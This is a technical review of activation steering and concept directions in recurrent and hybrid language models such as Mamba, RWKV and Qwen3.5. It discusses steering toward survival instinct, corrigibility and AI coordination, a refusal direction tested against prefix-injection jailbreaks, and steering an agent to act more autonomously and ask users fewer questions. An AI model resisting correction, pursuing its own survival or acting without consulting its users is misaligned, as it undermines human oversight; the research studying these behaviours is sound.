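A probe may detect a concept in Mamba or RWKV using a direction that has no effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues tested whether such directions have an effect by applying a steering method from transformers to both designs. They expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because these models compress all the information they retain into one small state. Steering did change the recurrent models' output, but often somewhat less than it changed the transformers' output.

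### Contrastive activation addition

The method, contrastive activation addition, steers with a difference in means. Rimsky and colleagues introduced it for transformers, and Paulo and colleagues reused their multiple-choice questions. Each question has two answers, one of which shows a particular behaviour. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it, one question asks whether the model consents to being made to speak in more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The other six behaviours are coordination with other AIs, hallucination, preference for immediate reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal.

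To build the vector, the researchers turn each question into two prompts that differ only in the answer letter at the end. They run the model on both and record the residual vector h_ℓ at the answer letter in every layer ℓ. They then average over all questions and subtract:

v_ℓ = E[h_ℓ | behaviour] − E[h_ℓ | opposite]

The activation at that position also depends on whether the letter is A or B. If the answer that shows the behaviour is (A) about as often as (B), the effect of the letter cancels out of the average, leaving mostly the effect of the behaviour.

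On new questions, they add the vector to the residual stream at one layer:

h′_ℓ = h_ℓ + m v_ℓ

The multiplier m usually runs from −3 to 3. A positive value should make the model more likely to choose the answer that shows the behaviour, and a negative value less likely. At m = 1, the added vector equals the difference between the two group means for that model and layer. Paulo and colleagues did not rescale the vectors to a common length, because activations differ greatly in size between models, so vectors of equal length have different effects.

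### Mamba against BTLM, and RWKV against Llama

The first comparison again pairs Mamba 2.8b with BTLM-3b, both trained on SlimPajama. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the same chat dataset, OpenHermes 2.5. The largest change in probability was 0.15 for Mamba, on survival instinct, and 0.2 for BTLM, on hallucination. Mamba responded somewhat less than BTLM on many of the behaviours. Sycophancy and refusal hardly changed.

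In the second comparison, RWKV-v5 7b responded less than Llama-2-7b-chat on some behaviours, again including sycophancy and refusal. Llama's larger effects were more erratic than RWKV's, since a larger multiplier did not always produce a larger change. In RWKV, positive and negative multipliers had similar effects from layer to layer.

Only the comparison between Mamba and BTLM isolates the effect of architecture reasonably well. RWKV and Llama were trained on different text, and their chat training also differed, because Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned RWKV on OpenHermes but used the existing chat version of Llama. Either difference could explain why Llama reacted more strongly and less predictably to steering.

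The way they summarised the results also exaggerates the effect of steering in all four models. For each positive multiplier, they took the layer where the behaviour was most likely, and for each negative multiplier, the layer where it was least likely. If a useless vector changed the probability at random, with a standard deviation of 0.02, independently in each of Mamba's 64 layers, the selected layers would still show a rise of about 0.05 for a positive multiplier and a fall of about 0.05 for a negative one, as if steering had worked. Neighbouring layers tend to behave alike, so the real distortion is probably smaller. But without random vectors for comparison, the weakest responses could be noise. The middle layers worked best in all four models, which is some evidence that the stronger responses are real.

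### Steering is unreliable in dense transformers too

Steering does not work dependably in transformers, which makes Mamba's smaller effects less informative. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) points out that the same intervention can work for one prompt or concept and fail for another, and that the right strength varies. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), the prompt template, dataset and layer also matter.

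Braun studied this problem in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same transformer that Paulo and colleagues compared with RWKV. The study covers 36 sets of two-choice questions about assistant behaviour and personality. For each question, Braun takes the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour, subtracts its score for the other answer, and measures how much steering changes this difference:

Δ = (score₊ − score₋) with steering − (score₊ − score₋) without steering

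The average Δ measures the size of the effect, and the share of questions with a negative Δ measures how often steering backfires. Paulo and colleagues report only probabilities for each behaviour, so a small effect in their results could come from a weak push on every question or from strong pushes in opposite directions that nearly cancel. RWKV's consistency across layers does not show which, because the effect could be similar across layers and still vary between questions.

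Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict how well steering works. Steering works better when the two groups of activations overlap less along the steering direction. When the differences between paired activations point in less consistent directions from question to question, the average effect is smaller and steering backfires more often.

Scattered differences also shorten the steering vector, and this matters for Paulo and colleagues' test because they did not rescale their vectors. If every paired difference has length one and the average cosine similarity between pairs of them is c, then for a large number of questions the length of the mean is about

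‖v‖ ≈ √c

The vector has length 0.8 when c = 0.64 but only 0.2 when c = 0.04, so the same multiplier changes the activations a quarter as much in the second case. This may be why steering did not change sycophancy in either Mamba or BTLM, although Paulo and colleagues did not measure how well the differences agreed.

Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, some with explicit instructions and some without. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. A successful steering vector is therefore only one of several directions that can steer the model towards the behaviour.

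Steering results can also depend on which concepts a researcher tests. To predict where steering works, Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured how often the logit lens gives the right next token for each concept at each layer. Across 24 controlled concepts in five transformers, a concept's highest score at any layer correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards a continent raised the target's probability by 0.77, while the typical change for concepts involving odd and even numbers was below 0.01.

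Part of this correlation is trivial, because concepts that the lens cannot read at all mostly cannot be steered either. Without those concepts, the correlation drops to about 0.5 in the two smaller models, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but stays high in larger ones. In Pythia, a family of transformers from the same period as the first Mamba, only 5 of 23 concepts could be steered at 160 million parameters and 9 at 6.9 billion.

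Probe accuracy is a poor predictor of these successes. In Gemma-2-2B, a logistic regression probe classified more than 93% of examples correctly at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. Billa's explanation is that if later layers pass the added vector on mostly unchanged, the output matrix raises the scores of tokens whose unembedding vectors point the same way, regardless of what a probe can find along that direction. This explanation fits concepts with a single-word answer better than broad behaviours such as sycophancy. Billa also ran the logit lens on Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.6B and found that the right answers emerged late in the network, as in transformers, but left steering these two models for later work.

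The gap between Mamba's 0.15 and BTLM's 0.2 is small against this record, and much smaller than the difference between the best and worst behaviours within each model. The experiment is evidence that difference-in-means steering works in both designs for some behaviours, but it cannot show that recurrence makes a model harder to steer.

### Adding a vector to the recurrent state

Recurrent models offer a second place to intervene. In what they call state steering, Paulo and colleagues compute the same difference in means from the recurrent state s_ℓ and add it to the state:

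u_ℓ = E[s_ℓ | behaviour] − E[s_ℓ | opposite]

Adding a state vector changed the answers of both Mamba and RWKV-v5 on the multiple-choice questions. Paulo and colleagues also tested state vectors on free text by giving RWKV-v5 the request "Tell me a story about dogs". Each vector came from a pair of short instructions, such as "Use French" minus "Write in English". They added the vector only once, at the last token before the answer, whereas ordinary residual-stream steering adds it at every token the model generates.

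A single addition can last because the state carries it forward. At each token, Mamba multiplies the old state by A(c_t) and adds B(c_t). If a researcher adds u to the state at token T, and the layer's later inputs stay the same, then after n more tokens the state differs from the unsteered one by

A(c_(T+n)) ∘ … ∘ A(c_(T+1)) ∘ u

The written terms B are the same in both runs and cancel, so u is only multiplied at each token by the factors that control forgetting. An entry that keeps 99% of its content at each token still holds 37% of the addition after 100 tokens, while one that keeps 90% has almost none left. RWKV's running total fades in a similar way. A GRU has no such simple formula because its update is nonlinear.

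During generation, steering also changes the model's inputs, because the words it produces are fed back in. With the French vector at a multiplier of 0.5, RWKV generated a story in French about a dog called Harry. But a model that has produced one French sentence will usually continue in French even without steering. To separate the vector's effect from that of the earlier French text, one could give an unsteered model the same opening sentence and see whether its story differs. Paulo and colleagues do not report such a test.

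Their other samples show how coarse the intervention can be. A vector for hate minus love made the dogs in the story sullen and unfriendly. Another vector was for text-message style minus novel style. At a multiplier of 1, it produced a message about new AirPods that mentioned dogs only in a hashtag. At a multiplier of 2, the whole story was "U ok?" These are selected examples, with no count of how often each vector worked.

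State steering has a precedent in the LSTM. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) optimised a vector until the model reproduced a given sentence, first with LSTMs and then with GPT-2. Each of these vectors represents a single sentence and is not a concept direction, but with GPT-2 the paper also derived a sentiment vector by subtracting the average vector for negative Yelp reviews from the average for positive ones.

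When Paulo and colleagues steered the state and the residual stream together, the effect was slightly larger than with either alone but smaller than the sum of the two. For survival instinct in Mamba, where the response was very irregular, adding the second vector slightly reduced the effect. Their explanation is that residual-stream steering already changes the state, because each layer computes what it writes to its state from the residual stream. The effects of the two interventions therefore partly overlap.

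The choice of layer could also produce some of this shortfall. If each separate effect comes from its own best layer, but the combined effect comes from adding both vectors in a single layer, the combined effect will usually be smaller than the sum, even when the two effects add perfectly within every layer. Suppose residual steering gains 0.10 in layer 30 and 0.06 in layer 40, and state steering gains 0.06 in layer 30 and 0.10 in layer 40. The best separate gains add up to 0.20, but combining the two in either layer gains only 0.16. The shortfall is therefore only weak evidence about how the state and the residual stream interact.

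### Stronger effects in newer experiments

Later work has steered recurrent models much more forcefully. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) computed a refusal direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones, using a block's output just before it joins the residual stream. When a linear probe detected a harmful prompt, they added the direction throughout the answer. Their main model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, and they also tested RWKV-6, the hybrid Zamba2-7B and two dense transformers.

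The table gives the share of answers that an automatic judge rated unsafe under prefix injection, an attack that uses fixed text to make the model comply.

| Model | Design | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | Mamba | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| RWKV-6 | RWKV | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Zamba2-7B, at the Mamba output | Hybrid | 31.7% | 5.0% |
| Zamba2-7B, at the attention output | Hybrid | 31.7% | 0.0% |
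| Mistral-7B | Dense transformer | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dense transformer | 25.0% | 0.0% |

The RWKV test used only 40 prompts, so the drop was eight answers and could partly be chance. A separate run at a different strength makes a real effect more likely, because the direction lowered RWKV's rate to 17.5%, while a random direction of the same size gave 82.5%.

The added vector causes the refusals, while the probe controls when it is added. When Bosco and Srinivasan switched off the probe and steered on every prompt, Falcon-Mamba refused 86.0% of harmless requests with alarming wording, up from 12.0%. As a defence, the probe and vector together only matched the much simpler method of returning a fixed refusal whenever the probe fires. The 86.0% result is more useful for studying concept directions, because it means the vector can induce refusal where the model would normally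 answer.

How the direction was computed mattered more than where it was added. In Falcon-Mamba, a direction computed from the block output reduced unsafe answers to 6.0%, whether it was added to the block output or to the residual stream. A direction computed from the residual stream left the rate at 100.0%. The judge counted incoherent text as unsafe, and only 10.5% of answers in a similar run were coherent, so the 100.0% rate does not mean that the model complied with every request.

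Paulo and colleagues computed their vectors from the residual stream, which may be one reason the vectors barely changed refusal in Mamba. This can't be a general explanation, since residual-stream vectors did shift other behaviours in their test, and Arditi and colleagues used such a direction to control refusal in transformers. Bosco and Srinivasan also found a narrow range of low strengths at which a residual-stream direction works without breaking the text. However, they measured whole answers, whereas Paulo and colleagues measured the probability of an answer letter.

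In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, researchers steered which concept a model names, using vocabulary directions they had found in the recurrent state. In the recurrent models, they edited the state and the residual stream together. Their best method, sign-guarded steering, succeeded in 426 of 446 cases in Mamba-1, 333 of 335 in Mamba-2, 677 of 728 in one version of Mamba-3, and all 621 in Nemotron 3.5, another model with recurrent layers. In the transformer Pythia, it succeeded in 298 of 399. Pythia has no recurrent state and received only the residual edit, so the higher success rates in Mamba don't show that it is easier to steer. Editing the recurrent state alone also steered which concept the recurrent models named.

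With a different editing method on the same prompts and at the same places, Mamba-2 had succeeded in only 114 cases and Nemotron in 130. Changing the method made a far larger difference than any gap between architectures in Paulo and colleagues' results, so a weak response to one method is poor evidence that an architecture is hard to steer. However, the vocabulary directions are built to raise particular tokens, so they should do best at naming a concept and less well on sycophancy or survival instinct, which have no such token.

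### Multiplying activations is a different intervention

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also use the word "steering" in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, but they multiply activations instead of adding a vector. They looked for places where Mamba-130M forces a lot of information through a narrow channel, and settled on layer 20. There they selected 668 of 768 "subspaces" whose activations vary strongly with Δ, the quantity that sets how much a new token changes the state. Mamba-130M's activations have 768 entries, so each subspace is apparently a single entry.

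They then set each of the 668 to zero in turn and measured how much the model's next-token predictions suffered. In 435 cases accuracy fell by more than 2%, and they multiplied these entries by 5. Another 155 made little difference, and they multiplied those by 2. In symbols,

x′_i = g_i x_i

where g_i is 5, 2 or, for the remaining 178 entries, 1. Removing almost any entry hurt or barely mattered, and the intervention changes more than three quarters of the layer, so it is hard to see these entries as a narrow bottleneck.

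Mohan and colleagues report an average gain of 8.27% over seven models and six benchmarks, with settings they tuned on general text rather than on the benchmarks. However, they give Mamba's average improvement as 23.32% and its largest as 17.5%, on the instruction-following test IFEval. An average can't exceed the largest value if both use the same measure. A separate table lists Mamba's IFEval accuracy as 72.5% both with and without the intervention. The seven models also include the already steered Mamba and a redesigned version that the researchers trained themselves, so the seven are not independent tests.

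Even if the improvements are real, they are not evidence for a concept direction. Adding a steering vector moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction. Multiplication makes positive entries more positive and negative ones more negative, so it pushes different texts in different directions. Mohan and colleagues also did not choose the entries by contrasting concepts. When they disturbed such entries, Mamba's predictions became worse on all nine factual relations they tested, from capital cities to record labels, as one would expect if these entries matter for nearly everything the model does.

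## How the memory of recurrent and hybrid models stores information

Most of the evidence for concept directions in Mamba and RWKV comes from the residual stream. The recurrent state could store information differently, because it can take any form as long as the layer's output to the residual stream is usable. The vocabulary directions that Wang and Reid found suggest that Mamba's state is at least partly linear. The clearest evidence that a recurrent state doesn't have to be linear comes from a small GRU.

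### Tokens stored by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat random sequences. The network reads up to nine tokens from a set of 30, followed by a marker, and must then output the same tokens in the same order. Each token it outputs becomes its next input, as in a language model generating text.

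When the marker arrives, all the network's information about the sequence must be in its state. Csordás and colleagues chose the GRU because it has only one state vector to edit, while the LSTM has two. They trained networks with states of 48 to 1,024 entries. All of them learned the task, and even the smallest repeated 95% of new sequences without a mistake.

If the state is linear, it should have a separate subspace for each position, with directions that hold only the token at that position. To look for these subspaces in any orientation, the researchers trained a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then ran the network on two sequences and copied the dimensions for some positions from the second state into the first. If the subspaces exist, the network should output the second sequence's tokens at those positions and the first sequence's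 tokens everywhere else. This always worked when the state had 1,024 entries and never worked when it had 64.

Perhaps, then, the state stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. A network that sees its own output could use these pairs to generate the next token, by looking up the pair that begins with the last token and outputting the other half. Edits to pair subspaces succeeded almost always at 256 entries and above, about half the time at 128, and only 1% of the time at 64.

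In the 1,024-entry network, the update gate for each entry closes sharply at a particular position and freezes the entry's value. In the 64-entry network, all the gates close gradually and together, so each new token enters the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues therefore proposed instead that a token has the same direction wherever it occurs, and that its position determines only the scale at which the network adds it. They call this an onion representation because the network has to remove the outer layer before it can read the next.

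To test the idea, they trained an edit that replaces one token at position j with another:

h′ = h + s_j ∘ (E[new] − E[old])

Here h is the state and E holds one learned vector per token. The scale is s_j = gγ^j + βj + b, with g, γ, β and b learned separately for each entry of the state. With a 64-entry state, this edit succeeded in 87% of cases. With γ and β fixed at 1, the edit could no longer learn how the scale changes with position, and it succeeded in only 21%.

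| Edit | 48 entries | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Size at each position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The size-based edit also works on the wide networks, which have linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues think this is because the gates close in order there too, and a separate decay for each entry can imitate that pattern. So the edit's success alone does not show that a network stores tokens by size. The conclusion that the small networks do so also depends on the failure of the two linear edits.

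### Why a linear classifier fails

An invented example with two tokens shows the problem. Let token a have the vector (1, 0) and token b the vector (0, 1), and let the network add the first token at full size and the second at one tenth. The four possible sequences give these states:

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| a, a | (1.1, 0) |
| a, b | (1, 0.1) |
| b, a | (0.1, 1) |
| b, b | (0, 1.1) |

A linear classifier can read the first token by checking which entry is larger, but it cannot read the second. The two entries always add up to 1.1, so all four states lie on one straight line. The second token alternates a, b, a, b along that line, and a linear classifier can only split the line at one point.

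The network avoids this problem by producing the first token and then removing it. If the first token was a, subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.1, 0) or (0, 0.1), and the second token is now as easy to read as the first.

The second token is much easier to change than to read. Changing it from a to b always means adding (−0.1, 0.1), whatever the first token is. This vector is also the difference in means between sequences that end in b and those that end in a. A fixed steering vector would therefore work perfectly on a concept that no linear probe can read. The edit that Csordás and colleagues trained has the same form, since the vector it adds depends only on the position and the old and new tokens. Their counterexample therefore counts mainly against linear reading, and much less against linear steering.

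The scheme extends to longer sequences if the sizes shrink fast enough. In a simplified model that Csordás and colleagues built by hand, each token enters at 0.4 times the size of the previous one. All later tokens together add up to less than 0.67 times the size of the current one (0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 and so on), so the current token always dominates. The ninth token has a size of 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007, so numerical precision limits how much the state can hold. The GRUs still learned such codes with 16-bit numbers, possibly because many entries hold redundant copies.

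Probes on the real 64-entry networks confirm that the order of reading matters. A linear probe recovered the whole sequence at once in 1% of cases, and a small nonlinear network did so in 4%. A newly trained GRU decoder recovered 98% of sequences when it received its own outputs as inputs, but only 25% without them.

A state with 64 entries has room for a largely linear code, even though 30 tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks of the same size that received a blank input at every step of the output phase. These networks solved the task too, and a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences from their states. The search for pair subspaces, which had failed on the original 64-entry networks, succeeded on these in 95% of cases, so the method can handle small states. The training setup can therefore determine whether a code is linear even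 when the architecture stays the same.

No one has found an onion representation in a model trained on ordinary text. The task uses random tokens, and only the networks with 48 or 64 entries relied on onion representations alone. A memory that the network must read in order would also be awkward for language, where a verb may need the subject's number regardless of the words in between. Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs would benefit from similar codes, and that transformers and state-space models could develop them, but they tested none of these models. They argue that large models may face similar pressure to compress because their features far outnumber the dimensions of their residual streams. The GRU refutes the claim that neural networks always store information along separate directions, but it gives little evidence of how often language models store it in other ways.

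### Separate keys in a matrix memory

Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet store each value in a matrix, together with a key, and this removes the need to peel off layers. Suppose a matrix memory stores the first token under the key k₁ = (1, 0) and the second under k₂ = (0, 1), again at one tenth of the size. The memory is then

S = e₁ k₁ᵀ + 0.1 e₂ k₂ᵀ

where e₁ and e₂ are the two token vectors. Multiplying S by k₂ gives 0.1 e₂, whatever the first token was. The small size makes the second token fainter but no longer hides it. The memory now needs four numbers where the GRU example needed two, and the values start to mix when there are more items than independent keys.

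Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, write out what a Mamba-2 layer reads from such a memory at token t:

y_t = Σ_s (a_(s+1) × … × a_t)(C_t · B_s) x_s

The sum runs over all tokens s up to t. Each x_s is the value stored for token s, B_s is its key, C_t is the current query, and the factors a control forgetting. For a given query, the output is a weighted sum of the stored values, so a concept with a fixed direction in the values keeps that direction in the output. This describes only what the layer can store, and finding out what a trained model does store requires experiments.

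### A sparse autoencoder for memory updates

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) adapts the sparse autoencoder to matrix memories. Each feature is a rank-one matrix, v wᵀ. A single update in Gated DeltaNet, v_t k_tᵀ, has the same form, so a researcher can replace one update with a feature. An ordinary autoencoder could treat the memory as one long vector, but each feature might then combine many updates, and would need 16,384 numbers instead of 256.

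The main experiments use Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. Each recurrent layer has 16 heads, each with its own memory matrix, and Young trained a separate autoencoder for each head studied. In the head that most of the paper covers, 316 of the 2,048 features were active at least once on held-out text. One is active at delimiters next to list numbers, and another on fragments of names that the text has just introduced.

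Young also derives a formula for how a small addition to the memory changes the score of a later token. Rearranged, the Gated DeltaNet update is

S_t = α_t S_(t−1)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged. (Young's paper switches between this layout and its transpose.) Suppose a researcher adds ε v wᵀ to the memory at some token. As with an addition to Mamba's state, whatever the layer writes later cancels out if its inputs stay the same, so the difference D between the edited and unedited memories follows a simpler rule:

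D_t = α_t D_(t−1)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)

The bracket removes part of whatever the memory has stored under the current key. If w is nearly perpendicular to the later keys, it removes almost nothing, and each token just multiplies the difference by its forget gate α_t:

D_t ≈ ε G v wᵀ

where G is the product of all the forget gates since the edit. When the layer reads its memory with a query q, the output changes by ε G (w · q) v. The last step converts this into a change in a token's score:

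Δscore ≈ ε G (w · q)(v · u)

Here u is the direction in the head's output that raises the token's score. This step assumes that the later layers pass v on without changing its direction much.

With ε = 1, w · q = 0.5 and v · u = 2, the edit would raise the token's score by 1 if nothing were forgotten. With ten forget gates of 0.95, G = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so the score rises by 0.60. This multiplies the token's probability by e^0.60 ≈ 1.8 relative to a token whose score has not changed.

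Young reports that the formula explains 98% of the variance in the measured changes. Young states in the main text that the formula has no fitted parameters, but the appendix describes estimating G by least squares, with one value for each combination of prompt, feature and token. With so much freedom, a close fit is not surprising. A fairer test used the formula to choose which direction to write for a given token. The formula usually predicted the sign of the change, with the token's score moving the right way in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but it predicted the size poorly, with a correlation of only 0.16 between predicted and measured sizes.

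The replacement test compares three ways of changing one update: putting in the autoencoder's most active feature, deleting the update, and putting in a random matrix. For each, Young measured how far the model's final probabilities moved from those of the unmodified model, using a distance called the KL divergence, where 0 means no change. These are the medians for one head in each of three layers:

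| Layer | Feature | Deletion | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |

The feature did better than deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions, though deletion is an easy baseline to beat. The feature avoided about 63% of the median damage in layer 9, but less than 30% in layers 1 and 17. On the 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, a version with differently shaped features did better than deletion at 88.1% of positions and avoided about 40% of the damage.

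For the generation test, Young wrote directions chosen by the formula into the memory at three consecutive positions, each at three times the size of the model's own update. When the targets were tokens that the model had originally ranked between 100th and 1,000th, they appeared in 33.3% of the 20-token continuations without the edit and in 100% with it. Across all four groups of target tokens, with 300 trials each, the rate rose from 8.3 to 25.0%, which means the edit never worked in the other three groups. Paulo and colleagues had already added vectors to the states of Mamba and RWKV in 2024, although Young calls this the first steering of a recurrent memory.

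### Where the autoencoder fails

The replacement test failed on Qwen3.5-4B, a larger model from the same family. Features did better than deletion at only 48% of 600 positions, which is no better than chance. The autoencoder for this model reconstructed the memory more accurately than the one for the 0.8B model, so poor training probably doesn't explain the failure. Young concludes that good reconstruction and good replacement become separate goals in larger models. However, an appendix reports success rates above 89% for all sizes of Qwen3.5, which contradicts the 4B result.

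The features also resemble the model's own updates less as the models grow. Among the features that match an update, the median cosine similarity falls from 0.262 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.152 at 4 billion and 0.085 at 27 billion. It's unclear how much this matters, because similarity does not predict whether a replacement works. In the 0.8B model, features that barely resembled the updates beat deletion about as often as the better matches did (89.0% against 91.4%). In a version of DeltaNet without forget gates, the median similarity was 0.997, yet features beat deletion in only 48.3% of cases. Young's explanation is that a memory without forgetting depends on everything the model has written so far, so replacing one update with a typical one does not help.

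RWKV-7 also failed, at 45.3%. Young attributes the differences between architectures to the shape of their updates, and describes Mamba-2's update as diagonal. But in the formula that Kale and colleagues use, Mamba-2 adds the product of a key and a value, as Gated DeltaNet does. If that formula is right, the shape of the update cannot explain why Mamba-2's features match its updates less closely.

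Individual features are also hard to reproduce. When Young retrained the autoencoder from different random starting values, fewer than 1% of the features had a close match in the other run, although the number of features of each broad type stayed fairly stable. A feature that is active on new names in one run may therefore be absent in the next, so it is risky to treat any single feature as a unit of the model's memory.

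The features may not need their special shape. Young also trained an ordinary autoencoder on the flattened memory and kept only the strongest rank-one part of its reconstruction. On the 0.8B model, this beat deletion in 91.36% of cases, compared with 91.25% for the matrix features. On Mamba-2, the matrix features did better, 82.9% to 76.3%, in an earlier and smaller run.

Steering results were also uneven. The generation edit had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials. On the 4B model, strengthening features that are more active at the ends of sentences reduced the number of line breaks per 400 tokens from 16.8 to 11.2, while strengthening random features raised it to 19.0. Strengthening features for proper nouns in another head did not change the share of capitalised words. Young attributes this to the lack of any feature in that head that separated proper nouns from other words.

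WriteSAE gives reasonable evidence that a sum of a few simple matrices can replace some memory updates in one small hybrid model and one small Mamba-2 model. Its evidence for concept directions is weaker, because the features come from reconstruction and Young assigned meanings to only a few of them.

### Which layers write the concept in a hybrid

In a hybrid model, both attention and recurrent layers add to the residual stream, so a concept that a probe finds there could come from either. Kale and colleagues investigated this with two-step questions. If a model is told that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and is asked where the ball is, it must first work out "Alice", a name that does not appear in the question. It can then use "Alice" as a key to look up the garden.

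They copied the residual vector at the last token from one prompt, the donor, into another prompt with different facts. In the donor, the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the office, a fact that stands in row 14 of the list. In the receiving prompt, Alice is in the garden, row 14 places Bob in the kitchen, and Carol is in the hall. If the copied vector contains the finished answer, it should make "office" more likely. If it contains the key "Alice", it should favour "garden", and if it only records the row, it should favour "kitchen". Nothing predicts "hall", so the researchers subtracted the change in its score from the others:

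key effect = Δscore(garden) − Δscore(hall)

They repeated this at every layer of twelve models and also trained a linear probe to tell which of three keys the model was using. Five of the models are hybrids that alternate attention layers with recurrent ones. In all five, the largest jump in the probe's accuracy came at an attention layer, although only four to twelve layers in each model have attention. By chance this would happen about once in 40,000 times, or once in 3,000 if two closely related models count as one. So when a model has to look something up to compute the concept, attention layers are probably the first to write the concept into the residual stream in a linearly readable form.

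The recurrent layers then pass the key along. In Nemotron-H, the probe first reads the key at layer 29, but the key effect keeps growing until layer 40, the last attention layer, where it collapses and the effect of the finished answer jumps. The 8-billion-parameter version of this model has 24 Mamba-2 layers and only four attention layers (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026). To test whether the recurrent layers contribute, Kale and colleagues replaced some of their outputs with outputs from a run in which the key was Bob. The lookup shifted partly from Alice's place to Bob's in all four hybrids they tested this way.

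In all twelve models, a linear probe can still read the key after the model has used it. In Nemotron-H, the probe can read the key both before and after layer 40, but copying the vector triggers a lookup only before that layer.

Some hybrids can also retrieve facts from recurrent memory without further attention. Kale and colleagues replaced the memories of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with those from a prompt in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by 2.7, and the effect appeared in all 200 stories. Swapping two places irrelevant to the question multiplied the odds by only 1.06. When the researchers rearranged the rows, the answer depended more on the key than on the position, as expected of a memory that stores each value under a key.

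Only four of the seven hybrids used their memory this way, and neither architecture nor training data explains which. Nemotron Nano 9B v2 did, but the 12-billion-parameter model NVIDIA derived it from did not. Nemotron-H no longer did so when the places were numbers. Where the effect exists, it usually changes the probabilities of the model's answers but not its first choice.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* locates the key in the recurrent memory more directly, with a simpler task. The model reads a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and must give the value for one of the keys. In Qwen3.5-9B, a group of three recurrent layers comes just before the attention layer that finds the answer. Replacing this group's recurrent state just before the last token with the state from a prompt about another key made the model answer the other prompt's question in 99% of cases. Replacing only the group's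 input at the last token never did. The state therefore holds which key to look up, and attention uses this to form its query.

These results differ on where the key comes from because the tasks are different. In the list of pairs, the question names the key, and the recurrent layers only have to remember it. In the story about the ball, the model first has to use attention to find the name. Attention does most of the final lookup in both tasks. No single type of layer writes all the concepts in a hybrid, and the roles of the layers could be different again for sentiment or truthfulness.

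Copying a whole vector or state shows where information is, but not whether it lies along a direction. A further test in *Who Asks, Who Answers* comes closer to testing this. The researchers fitted linear maps between the activations of Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2. They then used these maps to transfer the output of the relevant recurrent layers from one model to the other. The receiving model answered the other model's question in 98% of cases from Qwen3.5-0.8B to Granite-1B and in 91% from Granite to Qwen. For the larger pair, the rates were 99% from Qwen to Granite and 83% from Granite to Qwen.

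A linear map sends each direction in one space either to a direction in the other or to zero. So if the key lies along directions in one model, it should do so in the other. The success of a linear map would be harder to explain if the two models arranged this information completely differently. But the test covers only which word, from a small set, the question names. In larger models, several groups of recurrent layers contribute, and in Qwen3.5-27B no single group can redirect the answer.

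### Steering hybrid models

Researchers have probed or steered only a few families of hybrid models, such as Zamba2 (Bosco and Srinivasan) and Nemotron 3.5 (Wang and Reid). There seem to be no comparable published studies of Jamba, Qwen3-Next or Kimi Linear. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* includes Kimi Linear, but it examines unusually large activation values, not concepts.

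Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which combines Gated DeltaNet, attention and experts. The aim was to change how the model behaves as an agent, for instance whether it acts on its own or asks the user first. Yap trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after recurrent and attention layers, and then trained linear probes on the autoencoder's features. The weights of such a probe, w, become a steering vector by way of the autoencoder's output matrix W:

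v = Wᵀ w

In other words, the vector is a sum of the features' output directions, each weighted by its importance to the probe.

The vector for autonomy, which Yap added after a recurrent layer, had the strongest effect. Across 50 test scenarios, the average number of questions to the user fell from 1.04 to 0.12, and the average number of other tool calls, such as web searches, rose from 0.30 to 2.10, an increase of about one standard deviation. The vector for deference came from an attention layer and also changed the model's behaviour. These results don't show which type of layer writes these traits, because the residual stream at any layer contains what all the earlier layers have added.

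Two other traits could be read about equally well from the same layer, but steering them had different effects. Yap used the same autoencoder to find directions for risk-taking and for eagerness to use tools. The probes explained 79.5 and 79.2% of the variance, and the directions were almost perpendicular. The tool-use vector increased the number of tool calls. The risk vector made the model ask fewer questions but did not lead it to do anything else instead.

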